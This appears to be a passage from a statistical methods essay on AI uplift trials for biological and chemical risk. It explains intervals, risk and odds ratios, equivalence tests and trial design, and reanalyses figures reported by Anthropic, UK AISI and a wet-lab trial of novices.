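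When each step of a protocol depends on the last, fewer participants may reach the later steps, leaving less data on them. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with five people per arm and a three-day task. On the first attempt, 3 of 5 people finished with AI and 1 of 5 without, and Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −16 to 73 percentage points. Only one control participant reached the third day, so the pilot provides almost no information about whether AI helps with that day's work. Comparing only the people who reached it would also undo the randomisation, since those in the two arms may differ in ability.

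Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend segmented protocols, in which everyone attempts every part even after failing an earlier one, so each part keeps its full randomised comparison. These protocols are less realistic, because nobody gives a real novice a working sample after a failed step.

They also argue that uplift studies should replace formal hypothesis testing with rich description, because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. Their objection to significance tests is reasonable, since tests with five people per arm could hardly have detected anything. But variation between people is a reason to report an interval, which can be included without making the description less rich. Their observations, such as an earlier version of the AI telling people to press red buttons that didn't exist, are useful for explaining how AI helps or hinders but can't show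 how often it does so.

Very small panels also have low power when the outcome is a graded score. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 red-team study that compared average scores across 15 teams and found no significant uplift (p = 0.64). Even if the teams had been split 8 and 7, a t-test would have had 80% power only for an effect of about 1.6 standard deviations or more.

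### Baseline covariates

Some of the variation in results comes from differences between participants that a team can measure before the trial, such as reasoning ability or laboratory experience. Adjusting for a covariate whose correlation with a graded outcome is r multiplies the variance of the estimated uplift by about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment improves precision as much as adding a third more participants would, but with a correlation of 0.3 it is equivalent to adding only about 10% more.

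Trial designers can't easily know in advance which covariates will help. In the wet-lab trial, neither prior biology experience nor prior AI experience predicted success at cell culture. Nonverbal reasoning did, and each additional standard deviation was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success. For a task that about 60% of people pass, that accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance, so adjusting for it would improve precision about as much as recruiting 10% more participants. However, Hong and colleagues gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, and only 127 people took it. A test before randomisation would have covered everyone, and the eight weeks participants spent in their assigned arm could not have affected the scores.

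Measuring covariates takes testing time, and adjusting for irrelevant ones makes a small panel's estimate less precise. Adjusting for five such covariates in a trial of twenty people would typically widen the interval by about 20%. The team also has to specify its covariates in advance, along with its interval method and test.

### Better pilots

A pilot can keep a team from choosing a task that almost everyone fails, but it adds no precision by itself, and a small one is a weak basis for choosing a sample size. If 4 of 20 people succeed in a pilot without AI, Wilson's interval for the control rate runs from 8% to 42%. To detect a doubling of that rate with 80% power, the team would need about 20 people per arm if the rate is 40%, and about 256 if it is 8%. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials. Both use money and people that the main trial could have used, and people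 who have taken part in a pilot are no longer novices.

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as pilot participants. Agents could cheaply reveal broken instructions or unintended shortcuts. But they may behave quite differently from people, so their success rates are a poor guide to human success rates.

Romero-Severson and colleagues want a protocol that few or no control participants can complete, because an easy task leaves the AI little room to help. They suggest making tasks harder with time limits or mislabelled samples. But the wet-lab trial shows that a task too hard for the control arm may also be too hard for nearly everyone with AI. A sensible target is a task that some control participants can finish, with intermediate steps in case they can't.

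### Sequential designs

In a sequential design, the team analyses the data at planned points and may stop early, which saves participants when the effect is large. But each additional test adds a chance of a false positive. If there is no effect, a team that tests at the 5% level at five equally spaced points will still find one in about 14% of trials. Using a threshold of about 0.016 at each point would bring this back to 5%, but would make the trial somewhat less powerful if it runs to the end. Trials that stop early also tend to overstate the effect, and the ordinary 95% interval no longer contains the true difference 95% of the time.

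A sequential design can also help a team whose assumptions were wrong. Partway through, the team can check the overall success rate without separating the arms, then recalculate the sample size. The wet-lab plan implied an overall rate of about 30%, but the actual rate was 6%. An early check on a first group would have revealed the problem. But the organisers randomised all 153 people in a single batch, so there was no later group to enlarge. Recruiting in waves would have kept the laboratory open longer, while the AI models continued to change.

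### Pooling trials

Combining trials increases precision, as adding participants does. Five trials with ten people per arm and rates near 50% together give an interval half-width of about 20 points, the same as one trial with 50 per arm. The analyst should calculate the difference within each trial, then average these differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Adding up the successes across trials can mislead if the trials differ both in difficulty and in how they divided people between the arms.

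A pooled average is useful only if the trials measured similar things. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that comparisons over time are very difficult because people become more familiar with AI and the models change. They suggested shared task libraries and standard control conditions, which would make pooling more defensible but could lead researchers to settle on tasks that are easy to measure. Researchers also did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, for proprietary or security reasons. If unpublished trials tend to have different results, pooling only the published ones gives a narrow interval around the wrong value.

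METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year, or even recruiting continuously as new models appear. If the control conditions stayed the same, each new AI arm could be compared with control participants from earlier rounds as well as its own. Doubling the control arm this way would narrow the interval by about 13%. But as with control results borrowed from a pilot, analysts could mistake changes between rounds in recruitment or the ordinary internet for uplift.

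## Ratios, odds and estimates reported without an interval

Published uplift results often come as a single multiple, such as people with AI scoring 2.5 times as high or having 4.7 times the odds of success. The multiple may compare success rates, odds or average scores, which can give very different figures for the same people. Without an interval, readers also can't tell how much of the multiple could be due to chance.

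### The risk ratio and the odds ratio

The risk ratio is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is often something bad. In the invented trial (7 of 10 succeed with AI, 2 of 10 without), the ratio is 70%/20%, or 3.5.

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, p/(1 − p). The odds are 7 to 3 in the AI arm and 2 to 8 in the control arm, so the odds ratio is (7/3)/(2/8) = 9.3. The odds ratio and the ratio of success rates both equal 1 when the arms do equally well. Otherwise, the odds ratio is further from 1.

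When success is rare, the two are almost the same. With true rates of 2% and 1%, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02. At higher rates they separate, and converting one into the other requires the control arm's success rate p₂:

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p₂ + p₂ · odds ratio)

Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, the usual model for pass-or-fail outcomes, produces them. Odds ratios also treat success and failure symmetrically. In the invented trial, success is 3.5 times as common with AI, and failure is 2.7 times as common without it. The odds ratio is 9.3 whether it is calculated for success or for failure. However, most people misread "9.3 times the odds" as "9.3 times as likely".

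### Intervals for a ratio

An estimated ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so its distribution over repeated trials is lopsided. Its logarithm is closer to a normal distribution. The usual interval is therefore computed on the log scale, with the standard error

SE = √( 1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂ )

For the invented trial, the standard error of the log ratio is √0.443 = 0.665. The logarithm of 3.5 is 1.253, and 1.253 ± 1.96 × 0.665 gives limits of −0.05 and 2.56. Exponentiating these gives an interval for the ratio of 0.95 to 12.9. The control arm accounts for 0.40 of the 0.443 under the root, so the precision of the ratio depends almost entirely on the two control participants who succeeded.

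Fagerland and colleagues place the log-scale interval alongside the Wald interval among the traditional methods that do poorly unless the sample is large. P. A. R. Koopman's score interval, published in 1984, is a better choice. It applies Wilson's idea to a ratio. For each hypothesised ratio θ, the analyst finds the pair of rates p̃₁ and p̃₂ that best fits the data while keeping p̃₁ = θ · p̃₂, and then calculates

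T(θ) = (p̂₁ − θ · p̂₂) / √( p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/n₁ + θ² · p̃₂(1 − p̃₂)/n₂ )

The interval contains every θ for which T lies between −1.96 and 1.96. At θ = 1, T is the pooled z-statistic, so the interval excludes 1 exactly when the pooled z-test is significant. For the invented trial, the interval runs from 1.15 to 12.9.

The table keeps seven successes in the AI arm and varies the control arm.

| Control arm | Difference (points) | Risk ratio | Log-scale interval | Koopman's interval |
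|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 40 | 2.3 | 0.83 to 6.5 | 0.93 to 6.8 |
| 2 of 10 | 50 | 3.5 | 0.95 to 12.9 | 1.15 to 12.9 |
| 1 of 10 | 60 | 7 | 1.04 to 47 | 1.5 to 40 |
| 0 of 10 | 70 | undefined | none | 2.4 upwards |

In a control arm of ten participants, each success changes the difference in proportions by 10 points, but going from two successes to one doubles the ratio of the treatment success rate to the control rate. If the control arm's true success rate is 20%, it has between zero and three successes in 88% of trials.

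A common workaround for zero successes is to add half a success and half a failure to each arm. For 7 of 10 against 0 of 10, this gives a ratio of 15. Adding a quarter instead gives 29, so the estimate mostly reflects the size of the correction. Koopman's lower limit of 2.4 needs no such correction and fairly summarizes the data.

The log-scale standard error for the odds ratio is the square root of 1/7 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/8, which gives an interval of 1.2 to 73. This interval excludes 1, but the log-scale interval for the risk ratio from the same twenty people includes it, so a team should choose its measure as well as its method in advance. In R, the `BinomRatioCI` function in *DescTools* computes Koopman's interval. In Python, the *statsmodels* function described earlier for differences also computes it when set to compare ratios, with the "score" method and the correction off.

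### When a ratio is useful and when a difference is

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a task. If an AI system raises the success rate from 1% to 2%, 10 more people succeed. If it raises the rate from 20% to 40%, 200 more do. The risk ratio is 2 in both cases, so readers need the difference in success rates to know how many additional successes to expect.

A ratio is more useful than a difference for applying a result to a setting with a different base rate. Suppose analysts believe only 1% of people would succeed at the real version of a task without AI. Adding the invented trial's difference of 50 percentage points would give 51%, which is implausible. Multiplying by its ratio of 3.5 gives 3.5%, and Koopman's limits for the ratio give a range of 1.15% to 12.9%.

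Multiplying a baseline success rate by the ratio assumes that the ratio is the same for easy and hard tasks. Jonathan Deeks found some support for this in medicine in 2002, when he compared several hundred meta-analyses and found that ratios varied less from trial to trial than differences did. We don't know whether the assumption holds for AI uplift, but it can't hold everywhere, since a ratio of 3.5 is impossible once more than 29% of people succeed without AI.

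Ratios also suit models of misuse in which someone must complete several steps. If an AI system doubled the success rate on each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by eight. Anthropic sets some of its uplift thresholds as multiples. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic says it is not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model.

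For most trials, reporting both measures along with the counts they come from is best. Readers can use the counts to calculate anything else they need for a particular decision.

### How selecting significant results inflates estimates

Significant results attract more attention than others, and a small trial of a modest effect can produce one only by overestimating the effect, as the earlier example with ten people per arm showed. With 20 people per arm, Fisher's two-sided test gives a significant result only if the observed gap is at least 25 percentage points. A gap of exactly 25 points is significant only if one arm is at 0% or 100%. For example, 5 of 20 against 0 of 20 gives a p-value of 0.047, while 6 of 20 against 1 of 20 gives 0.09.

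Suppose the AI raises the true success rate from 10% to 20%. The test then shows significant uplift in about 7% of trials. All of these trials overstate the 10-point effect by a factor of at least 2.5, and their average estimate is 31 points. The ratio of success rates is undefined in about 63% of them because nobody in the control arm succeeds. In nearly all the others it is at least 4.5, although the true ratio is 2.

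Andrew Gelman and John Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M (magnitude) error. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is about 3.1 in this example. They also define a Type S (sign) error, which is a significant result in the wrong direction. Here, only about 1% of significant results would show the AI making people perform worse.

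The exaggeration depends mainly on power. For a normally distributed estimate, significant results overstate the true effect by about 13% on average at 80% power and by about 40% at 50% power. At 10% power, their average size is 3.7 times the true effect. Gelman and Carlin advise researchers to calculate these figures using a plausible effect size from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may already be inflated.

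Selection can happen without a significance test. A developer that ran several trials and publicised the largest multiple would exaggerate the effect in the same way, as would a journalist who picked the most striking number from a long report. Publishing every trial removes this bias from the record as a whole, but it doesn't make any single small trial more precise.

### Anthropic's 2.53-fold uplift

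The best-known uplift multiple published by an AI developer comes from the Anthropic trial on bioweapon acquisition mentioned at the start, which had 8 to 10 people per group. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports an average score of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Claude Sonnet 4. The published multiples of 2.53 and 1.70 are each model's average divided by the control average, apart from rounding.

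These are ratios of average scores, so the formulas for success rates do not apply to them. An average score of 63% does not mean that 63% of people would have succeeded. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so if success had required a plan with no critical failures, the success rate would have been zero in every group.

A ratio of scores also depends on how the rubric awards marks. Suppose Deloitte had added easy items that everyone got right, worth a fifth of the new total. The averages would have been 70% and 40%, and the same plans would have shown an uplift of 1.8 instead of 2.5. Rubrics change in practice. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, from the previous round of testing, Anthropic gives a multiple of 1.53 under an updated rubric.

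Anthropic does not define the ± figures in its account of the trial. The table shows the 95% intervals for Opus 4 under three possible meanings of ±, assuming nine people per group and computing the ratio on the log scale.

| Meaning of ± | Difference in scores (points) | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 25 to 51 | 1.7 to 3.8 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval for each average | 20 to 56 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
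| Standard error of each average | −1 to 77 | 0.8 to 8.3 |

The last meaning is unlikely. A standard error of 13 points among nine people implies a standard deviation of 39 points, so most participants would have had to score close to 0% or 100%. Under either of the other two meanings, Claude clearly helped people score higher on this rubric, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. The log-scale method may understate the upper limit when the denominator is as noisy as this one. Fieller's method, a technique for ratios of averages, gives an interval of 1.8 to 4.1 under the first meaning and 1.6 to 5.4 under the second.

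The uncertainty matters because Anthropic compared the multiples with two thresholds. It considered that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's estimate was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out the ASL-3 capability level and released the model with stronger protections. The rebuilt intervals all include 2.8, which supports that caution.

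Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not reach the bar. The log-scale interval for its multiple is 1.1 to 2.6 if the ± figures are standard deviations, and 0.95 to 3.0 if they are half-widths of 95% intervals. Only the first interval lies entirely below 2.8. Anthropic had other evidence, including expert red-teaming, but readers can't tell whether this trial would have been enough on its own.

Once the control group averaged 25%, no AI arm could reach the upper threshold, an observed multiple of 5, because that would require a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also unreachable if it refers to a difference in scores, since the largest possible gain was 75 points. Teams that express a threshold as a multiple need to check it against the control score they expect.

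### Anthropic's later trials

In a later series of trials, people with PhD-level expertise wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, Anthropic gives the average scores and their multiples of the control scores. Dividing each average by its multiple gives the control score.

| Model | Average score with the model | Implied control score | Multiple | Difference (points) |
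|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 31% | 1.32 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 50% | 27% | 1.82 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 34% | 1.97 | 33 |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the multiple barely rises, while the difference in scores grows by half. The Opus 4.5 control group did better than the Opus 4 control group, which Anthropic attributes to participants having four days for the task instead of two. A better control score lowers the multiple even if the AI adds as many points. Anthropic uses the internet as its comparison because it is the most accessible alternative to an AI system. If the internet becomes more helpful, multiples from successive trials will shrink for reasons unrelated to the models.

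Anthropic had specified in advance that a multiple above 2 would be an important signal of increasing capability. Opus 4.5's multiple was 1.97, and the text gives no interval. The trial had 10 people with the model and 11 without. If one of those 11 had scored about 6 points lower, the multiple would have reached 2. The text doesn't give the spread of individual scores either, but if their standard deviation was 15 points in each group, the interval would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. A trial of this size can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the team needed a rule for results close to the threshold. Anthropic does call its thresholds highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and adds that text-based protocols may correlate poorly with success in a laboratory.

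The second signal named in advance was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Opus 4.5 users averaged 5.8. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports an average of 4.3 for the 12 people who used that model, which would have met the earlier criterion. By then Anthropic had lowered the benchmark to fewer than 1.8 under a different version of its risk framework, having warned that it might revise the threshold. Sampling error would have made the comparison with 4.5 inconclusive anyway, because even with a standard deviation of only 1 failure, the 95% interval for the average would run from 3.7 to 4.9.

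Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than those of the six-person control group, but names no test and reports neither an interval nor the control group's average. It reports an average of 6.6 failures with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, although the earlier card gave the Opus 4.5 average as 5.8. The apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may be due to chance or to a shorter deadline, since the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four.

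In the chemical risk section of the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over a control group of non-experts who had only the internet, but gives no multiple, group sizes or interval.

Anthropic's strongest evidence on novel biological weapons in that card came from an exercise with six two-person teams, all using Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists, and Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If generalist and specialist teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time. But six teams are far too few to show that they were equally good, because the same ranking could easily occur if specialists had a moderate advantage.

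In the same exercise, expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools, and the teams did it in 16 hours. At eight hours a day, that implies a 36-fold speed-up. The 72.5-day figure is an expert judgement, and the graders' range of 40 to 95 days is not a confidence interval. Measuring the speed-up would require a control arm that did the work without AI.

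### The UK AI Security Institute's 4.7-fold odds

In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9.

The outcome is closer to a success rate than Anthropic's average scores are, because each protocol is either feasible or not. For protocols written by AI models, UK AISI used a 10-point rubric and counted scores below five as infeasible. It does not state whether the same cut-off applied to the participants' protocols. It also omits the two success rates, without which the odds ratio could describe very different effects:

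| Control success rate | AI success rate | Risk ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 | 15 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 | 34 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* treated a 4.7-fold increase in odds as an increase in probability, reporting that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol. That would be roughly right if almost nobody succeeded with the internet alone, but impossible if more than 21% did, because 4.7 times that rate exceeds 100%. The 4.16-fold figure from the study of computer-based biology tasks could be misread in the same way.

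The interval allows a rough estimate of the trial's size. Its limits are symmetrical around 4.7 on the log scale, as expected from a standard analysis. UK AISI does not specify the confidence level, but if it is 95%, the standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.26. To be that precise, a comparison of two groups would need at least about 130 independent results in each, or about 220 if the control rate was 10%. Either the trial was much larger than Anthropic's, or the analysis counted several protocols from each person. In the second case, the interval is reliable only if the analysis accounted for the similarity between protocols from the same person.

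Selecting for significance can't have inflated this estimate much. It is almost six standard errors from no effect, so a trial of the same precision would nearly always have been significant. The choice of which study to publish could still have exaggerated it somewhat, since UK AISI presents only a subset of its chemistry and biology findings.

Elsewhere in the same document, UK AISI writes that the best models score almost 90% higher than human experts at troubleshooting experiments. It gives the experts' score as 44%, so readers can work out that the models score about 83%. It gives no numbers for the finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. It adds that people who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but participants chose how much to use it, so more capable or motivated people may have asked more questions.

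### Reasons for limited disclosure

Developers and institutes say they withhold details mainly for safety. Anthropic considers some of its thresholds and results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too sensitive to publish, but shares its complete assessment with its external red-teaming and pre-deployment evaluation partners. UK AISI keeps the details of high-risk tasks private to prevent misuse. Before its trends report, it had shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

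Paskov and colleagues note that published uplift studies often omit key methods because of safety concerns. Commercial confidentiality is another reason. They approached people in industry several times and attribute the low response to limits on what those people could disclose.

Safety is a good reason to withhold a task, its rubric and the participants' answers, but hardly a reason to withhold the number of people in each group, the meaning of a ± sign or the width of an interval. The decision is harder for a control group's success rate, which shows how often people manage a dangerous task with only the internet. Even so, Anthropic published its control group's average score for bioweapon planning.

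Anthropic's trials have the most visible gaps, but those gaps don't show that it is the least transparent developer. When Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. That list is incomplete, because OpenAI had published a human uplift study of GPT-4 and biological threats, with figures, in January 2024.

Where full publication would be unsafe, an independent party could check the analysis. Kelly and colleagues propose that the strength of a causal claim should depend on how far others can verify it, and one of their levels requires an outside party to confirm that the code runs and produces the reported results. Anthropic's partners, who already see its complete assessment, could publish a short statement confirming the sample sizes, the test and the interval without revealing anything about the task.

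### What CONSORT 2025 asks for

CONSORT is a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials, mostly in medicine. Kelly and colleagues cite its 2010 version. They point out that STREAM, a newer framework for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, explicitly excludes randomised trials with people. CONSORT is therefore the closest established standard for reporting an uplift trial.

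Sally Hopewell and colleagues published a revised checklist in 2025. For every primary and secondary outcome, it asks researchers to report:

- the number of participants in the analysis and the number with available data, for each group
- the result for each group
- the estimated effect and its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval
- for binary outcomes, both an absolute and a relative effect.

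The difference in proportions is an absolute effect, and the risk ratio and odds ratio are relative effects. A report of the invented trial could meet these requirements in two sentences: "All 20 participants completed the task and were included in the analysis. With AI, 7 of 10 succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 without it, a difference of 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 74, Newcombe) and a risk ratio of 3.5 (1.15 to 12.9, Koopman)."

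The rule about precision applies to Anthropic's average scores, but the rule about absolute and relative effects does not. Anthropic could meet the precision rule for the 2025 trial by stating the exact group sizes and defining the ± figures. UK AISI has already published an interval. If each participant wrote one protocol, it would only need to add the number of people in each group and the number in each group who wrote a feasible protocol.

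## What a non-significant result does and does not show

A trial can fail to find a significant effect because the effect is small or because the trial has too few participants. Suppose nobody succeeds in either arm of a trial with ten people per arm, and 50 of 1,000 people succeed in each arm of a larger trial. Both trials give a p-value of 1, but Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −28 to 28 percentage points in the small trial and from −1.9 to 1.9 in the large one. The large trial is good evidence that the AI makes little difference on its task, while the small trial's result is compatible with an uplift of 25 points.

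Describing a non-significant result as "no effect" is accurate only if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter, which requires someone to decide how large that is. People often use the same wording when the interval still includes effects of that size.

### Reading an interval against a margin

A margin is the smallest uplift that would matter for a decision, and it is fixed before anyone sees the data. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if an AI system raises the success rate by 10 percentage points or more. The table shows how the developer could interpret five results.

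| AI arm, control arm | 95% interval (points) | Reading with a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10, 1 of 10 | 37 to 92 | The uplift exceeds the margin |
| 7 of 10, 2 of 10 | 7 to 74 | The AI helps, but perhaps by less than the margin |
| 6 of 10, 2 of 10 | −2 to 67 | Inconclusive |
| 80 of 1,000, 40 of 1,000 | 2 to 6 | The AI helps, but by less than the margin |
| 50 of 1,000, 50 of 1,000 | −2 to 2 | Any effect is smaller than the margin |

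A significance test only checks whether the interval contains zero. Results of 6 of 10 against 2 of 10 and of 50 of 1,000 in both arms are therefore both non-significant, although the developer should respond to them very differently.

Claiming that the AI helps requires the interval's lower limit to be above zero, or above the margin if the claim is that it helps enough to matter. Claiming that a system is safe to release requires the upper limit to be below the margin. A trial that is too small will usually support neither claim, and a high p-value should not count in favour of the claim that the system is safe.

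### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the margin. The standard procedure, which Donald Schuirmann published in 1987, is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. For a margin M, the null hypotheses are

p₁ − p₂ ≥ M (the AI helps by at least M)

p₁ − p₂ ≤ −M (the AI hinders by at least M)

If the data reject both null hypotheses at the 5% level, the analyst concludes that the true difference lies between −M and M. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two tests' p-values. Using two tests does not raise the error rate above 5%, because at most one of the null hypotheses can be true, as *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) explains.

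The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the matching 90% interval lies entirely between −M and M. Some guides are stricter. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) tells engineers and computer scientists to check the 95% interval instead, which amounts to running each one-sided test at 2.5%.

*The Organization of Inference* (2026) applies the test to AI systems, with a margin of 10 percentage points in the probability of success. It compares two setups on the same 40 tasks and runs two one-sided t-tests on the 40 differences. In one comparison the estimated difference was exactly −10 points, so the equivalence p-value was 0.500. An estimate on the margin is as likely as not to have come from a true difference beyond it.

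An uplift trial run for safety reasons often needs only the test against p₁ − p₂ ≥ M, because an AI that made a dangerous task harder would not be a reason to delay a release. Drug researchers call this kind of one-sided test a non-inferiority test, since they use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

Ruling out a small uplift takes a large trial. If the AI has no effect and both arms share a true success rate p, the number of people per arm needed for an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of M, at the one-sided 5% level, is roughly

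n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / M²

If both arms have the same rate of 6.6%, ruling out an uplift of 6.6 percentage points takes about 175 people per arm, and ruling out an uplift of 2 points takes about 1,900 per arm.

### Margins chosen after the results

A team that chooses its equivalence margin after seeing the interval can always choose one wide enough to contain it. If the upper limit is 6.9 percentage points, the team can set the margin at 7 and claim that the AI makes no meaningful difference. It could make the same claim with an upper limit of 30 by setting the margin at 31. Because such a claim can never fail, it adds no information to the interval.

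Choosing a margin in advance is hard, though. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) cites a description of this choice as one of the "most difficult issues" researchers face, and examines what they can still conclude if they did not set a margin beforehand. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises basing the margin on something substantive, such as an energy budget or a known level of noise, rather than picking a round number. Uplift researchers have little to base it on because, as Hong and colleagues note, there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices.

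One alternative is to report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of what language models can report about their own computation. With more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would have been significant in an ordinary test, so the paper reports how tightly the data bound the effect. This prevents researchers from choosing a margin that favors their conclusion, but readers still have to decide whether the bound is small enough.

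*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, to distinguish them from claims of equivalence. In one of its replications, with 33 observations, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations in either direction. The paper treats that result as inconclusive because smaller effects could still matter. The same approach suits uplift trials that had no margin, including the largest so far in a biology laboratory.

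### The wet-lab trial's main result

In the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, 76 novices had only the internet and 77 had the internet and AI models. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked without instruction and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which arm each one came from.

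The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The analysis included everyone randomised, and the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as not finishing. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the control arm (6.6%).

The difference in success rates was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% Newcombe interval of −9.9 to 6.9. The ratio of the rates was 0.79, with a Koopman interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Fisher's one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.759, so if the AI had made no difference, the AI arm would have done at least this well about three times in four.

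The next table shows the results of the score tests described earlier for several hypothetical effects. For each effect, it gives the pair of true rates that best fits the data and the probability of a result at least as unfavourable to the AI as the observed one.

| Hypothetical effect of AI | Best-fitting true rates (control, AI) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 points | 4.4%, 9.4% | 0.06 |
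| Adds 10 points | 3.9%, 13.9% | 0.006 |
| Adds 15 points | 3.5%, 18.5% | 0.0004 |
| Doubles the rate | 3.9%, 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Triples the rate | 2.9%, 8.6% | 0.01 |

The trial therefore rules out a gain of 15 points, as well as the 21.6-point gain its planners had assumed. It does not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because doubling a rate of about 6% adds only about 6 points, which is well within the interval for the difference.

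Whether the absolute or the relative difference matters more depends on the decision. An upper limit of 6.9 percentage points is reassuring about mid-2025 models if the concern is that large numbers of novices could soon complete this sequence of tasks. But if the concern is that AI could multiply a small number of successes, the possible 2.6-fold increase is not reassuring.

The trial was designed to test whether AI users did better, so it had no equivalence margin. The 90% interval runs from −8.3 to 5.4 points, so the smallest margin the data support is 8.3 points in either direction. Active Site says the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect, which is fair if "large" is measured in percentage points.

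### Two changes before unblinding

Hong and colleagues replaced their registered z-test with Fisher's test before learning who was in which arm, which protects the result from a biased choice of test. If the team knew that nine people had finished, they could tell that a normal approximation was unsafe, but not which test would favour the AI.

The change from the original z-test to Fisher's test made no practical difference for the main outcome, where the z-test would have given a p-value of 0.64. It mattered more for cell culture, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.059 for these counts, while the z-test would have given 0.042.

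With 95 successes and 58 failures, the normal approximation was adequate for cell culture, and Fisher's test is conservative, so the team could have kept the z-test for that task. But using a single test for every outcome is a reasonable rule, and registration is meant to prevent researchers from doing what switching now would involve, which is choosing a test because it gives a p-value below 0.05.

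After the trial, the team also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level. Participants had received too little material to reach the original mark reliably, and the new one matched what the staff achieved. Virus production was part of the main outcome, so the change could have affected how many participants counted as finishing. The team again made the change before unblinding, so it could not know which arm would benefit.

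### Results for the separate tasks

The secondary outcomes were success at cell culture, cloning, virus production and RNA quantification, the last of which was outside the core sequence. The table shows the results for all randomised participants.

| Task | Control | AI | Difference, 95% interval (points) | Ratio, 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
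| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

None of the differences is significant, but the rows support different conclusions. The cloning interval excludes a gain of 10 percentage points. The cell culture interval lies mostly above zero and extends to 28 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a large benefit there. For virus production and RNA quantification, the trial doesn't rule out a tripling of the success rate.

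Hong and colleagues also analysed the 128 people who kept to the protocol, mainly by attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 51 of 64 succeeded at cell culture with AI and 40 of 64 without it. The difference was 17.2 percentage points (1.5 to 31.8), with a one-sided p-value of 0.025.

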